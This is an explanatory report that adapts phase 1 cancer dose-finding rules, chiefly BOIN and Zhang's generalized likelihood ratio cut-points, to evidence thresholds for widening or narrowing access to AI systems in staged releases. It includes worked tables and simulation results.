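# Evidence thresholds for widening and narrowing access to AI systems, adapted from phase 1 dose-finding trials

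## What is a phase 1 interval design, and why compare an AI release with one?

Developers of AI systems often release a new system to a small group of users first, then widen access as results come in, or withdraw it if the results are bad. Widening access exposes more people to a system whose failure rate isn't known exactly, but waiting holds back something useful. Doctors who test new cancer drugs face a similar decision. In a phase 1 trial, usually the earliest clinical study of a drug, they raise the dose step by step, and after each small group of patients they decide whether to go higher, hold, or go back. Statisticians have written explicit numerical rules for that decision. This report compares AI releases with these trials because AI releases mostly lack such rules.

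### The dose ladder

Before a trial starts, the investigators choose a short list of doses, ordered from lowest to highest. *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* (Kojima, 2022) describes a breast cancer trial, TBCRC 024, that combined veliparib with radiotherapy. Its four veliparib doses were 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, taken by mouth twice a day. Patients enter such a trial in cohorts, small groups who all receive the same dose. TBCRC 024 used cohorts of three, and larger ones are rare, according to *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu and Yuan, 2013).

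After dosing, doctors monitor each patient for a set period (ten weeks in TBCRC 024) to see whether they have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect serious enough to count against the dose. Each patient either has a DLT or does not, so the record at each dose is just the number of patients treated and the number who had a DLT.

The investigators also set a target rate in advance, written φ, which is the highest DLT rate they consider tolerable. In TBCRC 024 it was 30%. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* that doctors generally assume both the benefit and the toxicity of chemotherapy grow with the dose. A dose too low to harm anyone is therefore probably too low to help patients, which is why a rate as high as 30% can be acceptable.

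Investigators run the trial to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Zhang (2023), in *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*, defines the MTD as the highest dose among those considered whose true DLT rate does not exceed the target, φ. Zhang observes that if investigators knew the true rate at the current dose, they should move up to the next dose after each cohort when the rate is at or below φ, and down to the next dose when it is above φ. Because they have only a handful of outcomes to go on, they can also stay at the current dose and treat another cohort there.

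Trials start at the lowest dose because investigators assume that toxicity rises with dose. If it does, the lowest dose is the safest place to start when little is known about the drug. Designs of this kind also raise the dose by at most one level at a time, as *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (2008) describes, so only one cohort receives a dose that is far too toxic before anyone decides on the next step. However, Liu and Yuan count it as an error to keep the dose below the MTD, because the patients in those cohorts receive too little of the drug to treat their disease.

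### From counts to moves

In an interval design, investigators choose the next cohort's dose by comparing the observed DLT rate at the current dose with two boundaries they fixed before the trial. The next cohort gets a higher dose if the rate is low, a lower dose if it is high, and the same dose if it falls between the boundaries. Liu and Yuan's Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design is one of the best known. The US Food and Drug Administration gave it a "fit-for-purpose" designation for dose finding in 2021.

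With a target of φ = 0.3, the BOIN boundaries are 0.236 and 0.358. The trial raises the dose if the observed DLT rate is at or below 0.236, lowers it if the rate is above 0.358, and otherwise keeps it the same. In Kojima's example of six patients, one DLT gives a rate of 0.167, so the next cohort gets a higher dose. Two DLTs give 0.333, which is between the boundaries, so the dose stays the same. Three give 0.500, so the next cohort gets a lower dose.

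The boundaries do not change with the number of patients, so the investigators can print the whole rule as a table before they enrol anyone. Kojima's version for φ = 0.3 is as follows.

| Patients treated at the current dose | Move up | Stay | Move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 DLTs | 1 DLT | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
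| 15 | 0 to 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |
| 18 | 0 to 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or more |

Counts of patients and dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at a dose accumulate across cohorts. If one patient in a first cohort of three has a DLT, the trial gives the second cohort the same dose. If none of the three patients in the second cohort has a DLT, the total at that dose is one in six, and the trial moves up to the next dose.

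The two boundaries come from a calculation about wrong moves. Liu and Yuan pick two reference rates on either side of the target. By default these are φ₁ = 0.6φ, low enough that the trial ought to move up, and φ₂ = 1.4φ, high enough that it ought to move down. At φ = 0.3 they are 0.18 and 0.42. Treating the three rates 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42 as equally likely beforehand, Liu and Yuan choose the boundaries that make the probability of a wrong move as small as possible. The lower boundary turns out to be the observed rate at which the data fit 0.18 and 0.30 equally well:

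λ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] ÷ log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))] = log(0.82/0.70) ÷ log(0.246/0.126) ≈ 0.236

The same comparison between 0.30 and 0.42 yields the upper boundary.

Even the smallest possible error rate can be high. Liu and Yuan say that dose decisions in phase 1 are often incorrect, and a binomial calculation shows roughly how often. Suppose the true DLT rate is exactly 0.3 and six patients receive the dose together. BOIN then raises the dose for the next cohort about 42% of the time, lowers it about 26% of the time, and keeps it the same only 32% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.5, far above the target, six patients would produce one DLT or none in about 11% of cases, and BOIN would raise the dose. Zhang's generalized likelihood ratio measures how weak such evidence is by comparing how well the data fit the tolerable and intolerable rates.

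BOIN also has a safety rule, because a trial can alternate between a dose that is too low and one that is much too high. Once at least three patients have received a dose, the investigators calculate the probability that its true DLT rate exceeds φ. If that probability is above 95%, they drop the dose and every higher one, and if it is the lowest dose, they stop the trial. With φ = 0.3 and the uniform prior that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use, the rule takes effect at three DLTs in three patients or four in six.

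At the end of the trial the investigators use the data from all the doses to pick the MTD, and here the assumption of rising toxicity does visible work. They first smooth the observed rates so that none falls from one dose to the next, averaging neighbours that are out of order. BOIN then selects the dose whose smoothed rate is closest to φ. TBCRC 024 shows why the smoothing matters. It recorded no DLTs in 3 patients at 50 mg, 2 in 6 at 100 mg, 2 in 12 at 150 mg and 1 in 9 at 200 mg, so the observed rate fell from 33% to 11% over the top three doses. Anyone who believes that toxicity rises with dose has to put that fall down to chance. Pooling the three doses gives 5 DLTs in 27 patients, or about 19%, for each of them. That is below the 30% target, and where doses tie below the target Liu and Yuan take the highest, here 200 mg. (TBCRC 024 itself ran under another design, so this is an illustration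 of the method and not the trial's own analysis.)

Investigators using an interval design lower the dose after a bad result because they expect a lower dose to be safer. The design doesn't check this assumption during escalation, because each decision uses only the results at the current dose. The assumption is usually reasonable in oncology, but it may not be for access to an AI system.

The 3+3 rule, a simpler predecessor of BOIN, is still widely used. Investigators treat three patients at a dose, then move up if none has a DLT, move down if two or three do, and treat three more at the same dose if exactly one does. After treating those three, they move up if only one of the six patients has had a DLT and move down if more have.

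Zhang points out that the 3+3 has no clearly stated target rate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report that BOIN selects the MTD more accurately than the 3+3 and treats a larger share of patients at that dose. More elaborate designs fit a statistical curve to the results at every dose and refit it after each cohort. Clinicians have been wary of these designs. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) lists among their worries that such a model is a black box and that they might not be able to overrule it. An interval design avoids most of these problems because anyone who can read the table can check the decision. That would also be useful in an AI release, where outsiders may want to know why access went up.

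### Staged release of AI systems

Software companies already release in steps. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes phased release as giving a new product or update to gradually larger audiences, typically a random selection of customers at each stage. Apple's App Store offers developers a seven-day phased release on a fixed schedule, and Google's Play Console lets them set the pace more freely. Phased release limits how many people a faulty feature reaches before the company notices, but it also delays good features for most people.

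Another reason to release AI slowly is that good results in testing may not carry over to use. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs for medical AI, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large retrospective study. It failed in clinics in Thailand because poor lighting and limited internet bandwidth caused it to reject images or time out. A small first release can catch this kind of problem while few people are affected.

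Recent guidance on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, assumes release in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lays out a sequence of gates: offline tests for lost abilities, then stress tests in a sandbox, then a "canary" release to a small part of live traffic, with monitoring and rapid rollback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for deployment with "clear criteria for release, update, and retraction", matched to an agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its setting. Neither requirement can be applied as a rule until someone specifies the criteria.

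Several authors have borrowed the structure of clinical trials. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, set out five phases for medical AI, numbered 0 to 4 to match those for drugs and devices. Phase 0 covers users' needs and the building of the algorithm. In phase 1, which drug researchers use to find the right dose, developers tune the algorithm for its clinical setting, for instance by trading missed cases against false alarms, and test whether people can use it. In phase 2, the intended users try it under controlled conditions. Phase 3 is a full clinical trial, and phase 4 is surveillance after deployment.

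In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) propose four phases for AI tools that defend computer networks: a review of the design with small tests, a controlled trial, a large trial in production-like conditions, and monitored deployment. Their proposal also allows an operator to recall a deployed tool that proves vulnerable to attack or does not work properly.

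Both schemes put the phases in a sensible order but leave open how much evidence a developer needs to move from one to the next. For example, they don't specify how many failures, in how many uses, should keep a tool out of the large trial or trigger a recall. A more recent roadmap, in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, is closer to the three moves of a dose-finding trial because it includes an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop. Expansion depends on "prespecified evidence of safety, benefit, and workflow fit", but the roadmap doesn't set the amount of evidence required.

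Quantitative rules for release do exist, but they use other statistics. Li and colleagues found companies' guidelines for phased release "often ad-hoc and qualitative" and proposed an algorithm to replace them. A company sets a limit on the total damage a new feature may do to some business measure, and a small acceptable probability of exceeding that limit. After each stage, the algorithm updates the estimate of the feature's effect and calculates the largest next group that keeps the probability of exceeding the limit acceptable. If no group is small enough, nobody new gets the feature. The algorithm controls the accumulated loss relative to a control group and has no counterpart to φ, a tolerable rate of serious events.

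The closest AI counterpart is a scheme by Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. The developer freezes each proposed change and tests it on fresh data. The change must improve at least one main objective by a preset margin without making any protected ability worse by more than a preset tolerance. It must also pass mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions, regardless of its test scores. Only then does it go to a limited canary release. Lonkar cites one family of clinical trial methods, group-sequential designs, which let researchers analyse a trial repeatedly while it runs without raising the risk of a false positive, but does not mention dose-finding. The scheme is used to decide whether to adopt a changed version of an agent, whereas a dose-finding rule would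 be used to decide how widely to open access to the current version. Lonkar has tested the scheme in a statistical simulation but not on a real agent.

*TrialDesignBench* (2026) uses 617 early-phase cancer trials to test how well language models recommend a trial design. Nobody appears to have done the reverse and published a rule that uses dose-escalation statistics to decide how widely to release an AI system. The clinical rules described here and their performance come from the trial literature, but their adaptation to AI access is new and untested.

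## How do two cut-points decide whether to move up, stay or move down?

To base a staged release on evidence, a developer has to quantify how strongly a round of results supports widening access. For drug doses, Zhang uses the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR), which compares how well the results fit tolerable and intolerable DLT rates. Investigators move up a dose when the GLR reaches an upper cut-point, move down when it falls to a lower one, and stay when it lies between them. The GLR extends an older method for comparing two specific rates.

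### Evidence for one rate over another

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the older method in 1965 as the law of likelihood. If a result is more probable under one hypothesis than under another, it is evidence for the first over the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong that evidence is. For example, a coin might be either fair or two-headed. Three heads in a row are certain if it is two-headed and have a probability of 1/8 if it is fair, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Five heads in a row give a ratio of 32.

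The statistician Richard Royall proposed 8 and 32 as benchmarks. *Generalized Likelihood Ratios for Understanding, Comparing and Constructing Interval Designs* (Zhang, 2023), the first version of the dose-finding paper, calls a ratio of 32 or more strong evidence, 8 to 32 moderate, and 1 to 8 weak. These are only labels on a continuous scale, and other authors place them differently. *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm* (Bickel, 2014) calls evidence "strong" from 8 upwards and "negligible" below 2.

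Deciding what to do requires a judgement about consequences as well as a likelihood ratio. Chalom and López de Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, explain that Royall separated the strength of the evidence from the decision that follows. They trace the idea to Laplace, who held that the number of judges needed to convict a prisoner should depend on whether the punishment is a fine or death. In Zhang's rule, the GLR measures the evidence, and the investigators choose the cut-points to reflect their view of the consequences.

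Chiuzan, Garrett-Mayer and Yeatts (2013), in *A Likelihood-Based Approach for Computing the Operating Characteristics*, applied the law of likelihood to phase 1 trials in its original form. They compared one DLT rate with another and used the ratio to work out how often the 3+3 rule yields only weak evidence, and how often the evidence favours the right rate. A later design by Chiuzan and others uses the same comparison to choose doses. iAdapt's *Trial implementation*, a guide to software for that design, gives an example with an acceptable rate of 0.15 and an unacceptable rate of 0.40. If one patient in three has a DLT, the likelihood ratio is

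(0.15 × 0.85²) ÷ (0.40 × 0.60²) ≈ 0.75

The trial moves up because the ratio of 0.75 is above the cut-off of 1/2, even though the data fit the unacceptable rate slightly better. Two DLTs in three patients give a ratio of 0.2, which is below the cut-off, so the investigators declare the dose unsafe. They need two-to-one evidence of harm to stop, but they can continue without any evidence of safety.

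The answer also depends on which two rates the investigators pick. If they compare 0.20 with 0.60 instead, one DLT in three patients gives a ratio of 1.33, so the same result now favours the acceptable rate. Zhang accepts that comparing two single rates can help build a design with good properties, but objects that the comparison may not match any real scientific question. Investigators mainly want to know whether the DLT rate is above the target, not whether it is 0.15 or 0.40.

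### From two rates to two ranges

Zhang therefore compares two ranges for p, the true DLT rate at the current dose. One hypothesis is that p is at or below φ, and the other is that p is above φ. Statisticians call such hypotheses composite because each contains many possible rates.

The original law of likelihood cannot be used to compare composite hypotheses, which each cover a range of toxicity rates. If φ is 0.25, for example, true DLT rates of 0.05 and 0.25 are both tolerable, but the chance of exactly one DLT in three patients is about 14% at the first rate and about 42% at the second. The hypothesis that the dose is tolerable therefore doesn't give this result a single probability. According to Chalom and López de Prado, the statistician A. W. F. Edwards dismissed composite hypotheses as "uninteresting to science", and Royall thought it an advantage that the law left them out.

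One of Royall's own examples shows why a trial might need hypotheses that cover a range of success rates. A new treatment succeeded in nine of 17 patients, and the doctors wanted to know whether its success rate was above 20%, which was thought to be about the rate for the standard treatment. Royall suggested comparing selected pairs of rates, one from each side of 20%. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, replies that the choice of pairs is subjective and that even many such comparisons may not answer the original question.

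Zhang represents each range by its best-fitting rate. The GLR is the likelihood of one range's best-fitting rate divided by the likelihood of the other's. In Royall's example, the GLR is 91 in favour of a success rate above 20%, well past the benchmark for strong evidence.

The argument for this generalized law of likelihood starts from two assumptions. First, if every rate in range A fits the data better than every rate in range B, the data support A over B. Second, if the data support a hypothesis over B, they also support any broader hypothesis it implies over B. Now suppose the best-fitting rate in A fits better than every rate in B. By the first assumption, the data support that single rate over B. Since that rate lies in A, the data also support A over B by the second assumption.

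This proves only which side the data support. The cut-points also depend on using the ratio to measure the strength of that support. Zhang says this seems natural, but the two assumptions do not imply it.

### The formula and the rule

Suppose x of the n patients treated at the current dose have had a DLT, and that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. The likelihood of a true rate p is then

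L(p) = pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

This is highest when p equals the observed rate, x/n, written p̂, and it falls steadily on both sides of that peak.

If the observed rate is below φ, the peak lies in the tolerable range, so the best-fitting tolerable rate is p̂ itself. The likelihood falls from there on, so the best-fitting intolerable rate is the one closest to the peak, just above φ. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives

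GLR = (p̂/φ)ˣ × [(1 − p̂)/(1 − φ)]ⁿ⁻ˣ  when p̂ < φ

If the observed rate is above φ, the peak lies in the intolerable range and the best-fitting tolerable rate is φ. The fraction turns over:

GLR = (φ/p̂)ˣ × [(1 − φ)/(1 − p̂)]ⁿ⁻ˣ  when p̂ > φ

If the observed rate is exactly φ, the GLR is 1. Values above 1 favour a tolerable rate, and values below 1 favour an intolerable one. Zhang's rule then has three parts:

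- Move up if the GLR is at least k1.
- Move down if the GLR is at most 1/k2.
- Otherwise stay, and treat another cohort at the same dose.

Using 1/k2 puts both cut-points on the same scale. If k2 is 1.1, the trial moves down when the best-fitting intolerable rate fits the data at least 1.1 times as well as the best-fitting tolerable rate.

When φ = 0.25 and none of three patients has a DLT, the observed rate is 0 and the GLR is (1/0.75)³ ≈ 2.37. If one of the three has a DLT, the observed rate is 1/3, which is above the target, and the GLR is (0.25 ÷ 0.333) × (0.75 ÷ 0.667)² ≈ 0.949, or 1/1.05. The table applies two pairs of cut-points that Zhang tested, both with k1 = 1.5 but with different values of k2.

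| Patients | DLTs | GLR at φ = 0.25 | k1 = 1.5, k2 = 1.05 | k1 = 1.5, k2 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.37 | Up | Up |
| 3 | 1 | 1/1.05 | Down | Stay |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3.16 | Down | Down |
| 6 | 0 | 5.62 | Up | Up |
| 6 | 1 | 1.13 | Stay | Stay |
| 6 | 2 | 1/1.11 | Down | Down |
| 6 | 3 | 1/2.37 | Down | Down |

The two pairs lead to different decisions when one of three patients has a DLT, which gives a GLR of 0.949. With the first pair (k2 = 1.05), the trial moves down if the GLR is 0.952 or less, so it moves down. With the second (k2 = 1.1), the limit is 0.909, so the trial stays and treats another cohort at the same dose. Under the first pair, a cohort of three new patients at a dose therefore always triggers a move, unless there is no higher or lower dose to move to.

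A change of 0.05 in a cut-point has this effect because small groups can produce only a few GLR values. Three patients can have zero, one, two or three DLTs, and only zero favours a tolerable rate. Any k1 above 1 and up to 2.37 therefore leads to the same decisions after three patients, while a higher k1 prevents moving up until more patients have received the dose. In effect, a developer who sets k1 also sets a minimum number of tests before access can widen.

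All of this evidence is weak by Royall's benchmarks. Zhang calculated the GLR for three to six patients with targets of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. Even with no DLTs, it stayed below 8, except for six patients at a target of 0.3, where it was 8.5. At φ = 0.25, a dose would need eight patients without a DLT to reach 8 and thirteen to reach 32. Evidence of harm builds up much faster, with three DLTs in three patients giving a GLR of 1/64. Zhang notes that late-stage trials commonly require a ratio of about 6.82, but thinks a lower standard may suit a small dose-finding study. A k1 of 1.5 lets a trial move up on evidence that is "negligible" on Bickel's scale.

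Zhang's rule is still an interval design, because the GLR always falls as the observed rate rises. But its boundaries shift as results come in, because the logarithm of the GLR grows in proportion to n, making the same observed rate stronger evidence when there are more patients. With φ = 0.25 and k1 = 1.5, the observed rate must be below about 10% to move up after six patients and below about 16% after eighteen. BOIN keeps its boundaries constant, so the amount of evidence behind a move varies with n.

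The two rules can lead to different decisions on ordinary results. With a target of 0.3, BOIN moves up after one DLT in six patients. The GLR for that result is 1.33, so a trial with k1 = 1.5 stays at the current dose.

A trial also needs a rule for abandoning a dose, because k2 only determines when to move down one dose. Zhang's main version uses BOIN's safety rule. An alternative drops the dose and all higher ones once the GLR is 1/3.87 or less, which corresponds to a conventional significance test at the 5% level. At φ = 0.25, two DLTs in three patients would move the trial down without ruling the dose out, but four in six, with a GLR of 1/9.99, would rule it out.

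### Why stay at all?

In other interval designs, investigators choose a range around the target, often φ minus 0.05 to φ plus 0.05, and treat staying as the right decision if the true rate lies inside it. In the first version of the paper, Zhang doubts that staying is right for any range of true rates. If investigators knew the true rate, they would learn nothing more about toxicity from another cohort, so in Zhang's view only a lack of evidence can justify staying.

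This is convincing if the only purpose of another cohort is to learn. But its patients are also being treated, and a dose close to the target may be the best available. An investigator who knew that the current dose's toxicity rate was just under φ might reasonably keep using that dose, because the next one up is probably too toxic. An AI developer may likewise hold access at one level either because the tests are inconclusive or because that level seems about right. More testing would be expected to lead to a move only in the first case.

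More patients usually resolve an inconclusive result. Zhang's 2009 paper shows that as data accumulate, the GLR grows without limit if the true rate is below φ and shrinks towards zero if it is above. If the true rate is exactly φ, the GLR does neither. In that case, the paper's large-sample formula implies that at a single look, a rule with k1 = 1.5 and k2 = 1.05 would move up about 18% of the time, move down about 38% and stay about 44%, however many patients had received the dose. Investigators who look repeatedly have more chances to make a mistaken move.

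### Combining results

Investigators have to recalculate the GLR from the total counts after each cohort, because multiplying the GLRs from separate cohorts gives the wrong answer. Suppose one of three patients in the first cohort has a DLT and none of three in the second does. At φ = 0.25, the two GLRs are 0.949 and 2.37, and their product is 2.25, enough to move up. The correct GLR for one DLT in six patients is 1.13, so the trial stays at the same dose. The product is wrong because it uses a different best-fitting tolerable rate for each cohort, 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second, although both received the same dose.

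Unlike likelihood ratios for two fixed rates, GLRs can't be multiplied together. Chalom and López de Prado regard this as the greatest problem with the generalized law and write that it makes combining evidence from several sources impossible. That claim is too strong for a dose-finding trial, where the investigators have all the counts and can pool them. But the problem would matter for an AI release if several testing teams each reported a GLR without the number of tests and failures behind it.

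Zhang describes a joint version of the GLR that uses the data from every dose tried so far and assumes that the true DLT rate never falls as the dose rises. It multiplies the likelihoods for all the doses, then finds the best-fitting set of rates under this assumption twice, once with the current dose's rate at or below φ and once with it at or above φ.

In Zhang's example, φ is again 0.25 and the trial has reached its third dose. So far, there have been no DLTs in three patients at dose 1, one in six at dose 2, and none in three at dose 3. The GLR for dose 3 alone is 2.37, but the joint GLR is only 1.53.

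Start with the case in which dose 3 is tolerable. On its own, dose 3 fits best with a rate of 0, and dose 2 with a rate of 1/6. That combination breaks the assumption, since the rate would fall as the dose rose. The best permitted compromise gives both doses the same rate, one DLT in nine patients, and the likelihood is (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.0433. If dose 3 is intolerable, its best rate is 0.25. Dose 2 can keep its own best rate of 1/6, which is lower, so no compromise is necessary. The likelihood is (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ × 0.75³ ≈ 0.0283. Dividing 0.0433 by 0.0283 gives 1.53. (Dose 1 has no DLTs, so its best rate is 0 in both cases and it does not affect the ratio.)

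With k1 = 1.5 the trial still moves up, but narrowly. The DLT at dose 2 has weakened the case for dose 3 because the calculation assumes that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. If that assumption is false, the DLT at dose 2 may be weak evidence about dose 3, and weakening the case on that basis is a mistake. The single-dose GLR doesn't use the assumption.

Zhang recommends the single-dose version over the joint one. The two performed about equally well in simulations, but investigators can print the single-dose rule as a table before the trial, while the joint version needs special software at every decision. Investigators can also calculate a GLR by fitting a specific curve to the rates at all doses. This uses the data more efficiently if the curve is roughly right, but can bias the result if the curve is wrong.

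### Is the best case on each side a fair comparison?

The most common alternative to the GLR is the Bayes factor. Before the trial, investigators give each rate in the tolerable and intolerable ranges a weight for how plausible they think it is within its range. They then calculate the weighted average likelihood for each range and divide one average by the other. The GLR uses only the highest likelihood in each range, without weights. Bickel, who supports the GLR, acknowledges that it "remains controversial", partly because it can differ greatly from the Bayes factor.

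The GLR and the Bayes factor can differ enough to change a decision. Suppose one of three patients has a DLT and φ = 0.25. The GLR is 1/1.05, which slightly favours an intolerable rate. If all tolerable rates from 0 to 0.25 are equally plausible, and so are all intolerable rates from 0.25 to 1, the Bayes factor is 1.06, which slightly favours a tolerable rate. With no DLTs in three patients, the GLR is 2.37 and the Bayes factor is 6.5. The Bayes factor is higher because it averages over all intolerable rates, including those such as 0.9 that fit the data very badly. The GLR is based only on the intolerable rate that fits the data best.

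Zhang replies in the 2009 paper that the weights come from outside the data, so a Bayes factor may not be an objective measure of what the data show. In the same example, if the investigators think that no rate above 0.5 is plausible and spread the intolerable weight evenly from 0.25 to 0.5, the Bayes factor for one DLT in three changes from 1.06 to 1/1.63. The evidence then points the other way, even though the patients' results are the same. When the developer of an AI system chooses the weights, outsiders might reasonably prefer a measure that leaves less room for choice.

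Another critic, the statistician Jeffrey Blume, objected that there are several ways to extend the law of likelihood to ranges and no single correct one. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* acknowledges this but does not treat the choice of methods as a problem. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013), for example, defines a different measure that also agrees with the ordinary likelihood ratio when each hypothesis is a single rate. Blume also argued that a graph of the likelihood needs no summary. Zhang answers that people often have to decide whether the data support one hypothesis over another, and by how much. Investigators have to do this when they choose the next patient's dose.

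Bickel defends the GLR more formally, arguing that a good measure of evidence should never give a narrow hypothesis more support than a broader one that contains it. It should also equal the change in the odds that the data would produce under some set of prior weights. Bickel proves that only the GLR has both properties. The second offers limited reassurance, because the proof puts all the prior weight on the best-fitting rate on each side, and nobody could have chosen those rates before seeing the results.

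In the dose-finding paper, Zhang concedes part of the objection. An ordinary likelihood ratio between two single rates is also a Bayes factor, regardless of the prior weights, but the GLR can't be interpreted that way. Zhang also mentions "pathological examples" in which the law is of questionable value, but maintains that the GLR agrees with common statistical practice in real late-stage trials.

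For decisions about moving up, the best-case comparison is cautious because it tests the results against an intolerable rate only just above φ. But it is also generous, because after a round with no DLTs it uses a rate of exactly zero for the tolerable side, which is hard to believe of a cancer drug or an AI system. If the lowest believable rate were 0.10, three patients without a DLT would give a ratio of (0.90/0.75)³ ≈ 1.73 instead of 2.37. That would still be enough to move up with k1 = 1.5, but not with k1 = 2.

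## Do trials do better when moving up needs more evidence than moving down?

In simulations, they mostly do. Zhang found that trials requiring more evidence to move up than to move down treated fewer patients above the MTD. They usually identified the MTD about as often, but did so somewhat less often when most of the doses were safe. None of the established designs that Zhang examined consistently requires more evidence to move up.

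### How much evidence existing designs require

Every interval design has GLR cut-points, even if its inventors never calculated a GLR. Zhang found them by putting the observed DLT rates at which each design switches from one move to another into the GLR formula. With φ = 0.25, for example, BOIN moves up at an observed rate of 0.197 or less. For six patients, that rate has a GLR of 1.05, which is BOIN's implied k1.

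The table gives the implied cut-points for six patients at φ = 0.25 and the resulting moves. Three designs are new to this report: the toxicity equivalence range (TEQR) design, the modified toxicity probability interval (mTPI) design and the i3+3. All three use a range of acceptable rates around the target, here 0.20 to 0.30. The 3+3 has no exact boundaries, so Zhang could give only ranges for it.

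| Design | k1 (up) | k2 (down) | After 1 DLT in 6 | After 2 DLTs in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 1.00–1.13 | 1.05–1.11 | Up | Down |
| BOIN | 1.05 | 1.04 | Up | Down |
| TEQR | 1.04 | 1.04 | Up | Down |
| i3+3 | 1.04 | 1.22 | Up | Stay |
| mTPI | 1.24 | 1.84 | Stay | Stay |
| Zhang's rule | 1.5 | 1.05 or 1.1 | Stay | Down |

All the existing designs act on very weak evidence. For groups of three to six patients and targets of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, every implied cut-point is below 2, while Royall's benchmark for moderate evidence is 8.

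BOIN requires almost the same evidence in both directions. This fits its derivation, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes as treating the possible mistakes as equally serious. The i3+3 and mTPI designs require clearly more evidence to move down than to move up. A trial that reaches an overly toxic dose therefore tends to stay there longer, so these designs lean towards higher doses.

The i3+3 design allows for chance before lowering the dose. When the observed rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) is above the acceptable range, the investigators check what the rate would have been with one fewer DLT. If that rate is below the range, they keep the dose the same. For example, two DLTs in six patients give a rate of 0.333, and one would have given 0.167. If the acceptable range lies between those rates, the next cohort gets the same dose.

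The mTPI design can keep a trial at the same dose even when that dose is probably too toxic, because it divides the probability of each range of DLT rates by the range's width. *On the Interval-Based Dose-Finding Designs* (Ji and Yang, 2017) discusses a trial with a target rate of 0.3 and an acceptable range of 0.25 to 0.35, in which three of six patients have a DLT. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is now an 80% probability that the true rate is above 0.35 and only a 13% probability that it is in the acceptable range. But the acceptable range scores 0.13 ÷ 0.10, or about 1.3, and the range above it scores 0.80 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.2, so the trial stays at the same dose.

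Ji and Yang relate this to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, because the narrow acceptable range counts as the simpler hypothesis. They accept that many safety review boards would object to staying at a dose where half the patients had a DLT. A later version, mTPI-2, removes the narrow range's advantage by cutting the wide ranges into pieces of the same width.

Zhang finds it hard to imagine a general reason for requiring more evidence to move down than to move up. DLTs are serious, so caution would suggest requiring more evidence to move up. Investigators could do this in an existing design by making its acceptable range lopsided, but Zhang considers that ad hoc and less intuitive than setting k1 above k2. Under-treatment also matters, so the case for a high k1 depends partly on how much it reduces accuracy and benefit.

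### Zhang's simulated trials

Zhang measured part of that disadvantage by simulating trials that tested four, six or eight doses and enrolled patients in cohorts of three. The maximum number of patients was six times the number of doses, so a six-dose trial had at most 36. Each trial used a new set of true DLT rates, drawn at random between zero and γφ and sorted from lowest to highest. A larger multiplier γ tends to make the doses more dangerous. Each dose has a 60% chance of being tolerable when γ is 5/3, 50% when it is 2, and 40% when it is 5/2.

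Zhang combined three values of γ, three targets and three numbers of doses into 27 scenarios, and simulated 10,000 trials of each design in every scenario. Every trial started at the lowest dose. The results for six doses, φ = 0.25 and γ = 2 were as follows.

| Design | Trials that found the MTD | Patients treated above the MTD |
|---|---|---|
| BOIN | 44.1% | 28.9% |
| TEQR | 44.8% | 28.7% |
| mTPI | 44.3% | 30.5% |
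| i3+3 | 43.8% | 35.6% |
| GLR, k1 = 1.5, k2 = 1.1 | 44.0% | 26.4% |
| GLR, k1 = 1.5, k2 = 1.05 | 42.2% | 22.5% |

All six versions picked the wrong dose in more than half of their trials. With 10,000 trials each, differences in accuracy of up to about 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance, so only the version in the last row is clearly less accurate than BOIN. The differences in over-treatment are much larger. In a trial of about 36 patients, BOIN treated roughly ten above the MTD, the i3+3 nearly 13, and the GLR rule with k2 = 1.05 about eight.

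Nearly all of the gap between BOIN and that last version comes from what they do when exactly one-sixth of the patients at a dose have had a DLT. At φ = 0.25 with cohorts of three, the two rules make the same move after every other possible result for up to 18 patients at a dose. When one-sixth have had a DLT, BOIN moves up, but a trial with k1 = 1.5 stays at the same dose because the GLR is only 1.13 for one DLT in six patients, 1.27 for two in 12 and 1.44 for three in 18.

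A cautious rule loses more accuracy when the MTD is likely to be high on the ladder, because a trial that stays at the same dose more often can run out of patients before it reaches the upper doses. With eight doses, φ = 0.25 and γ = 5/3, BOIN found the MTD in 32.4% of trials and the GLR rule with k2 = 1.05 found it in 29.4%, its largest loss of accuracy against BOIN in the 27 scenarios. But the GLR rule over-treated only 14.4% of patients, compared with 20.1% under BOIN. With k2 = 1.1, it found the MTD in 31.8% of trials and over-treated 17.4% of patients.

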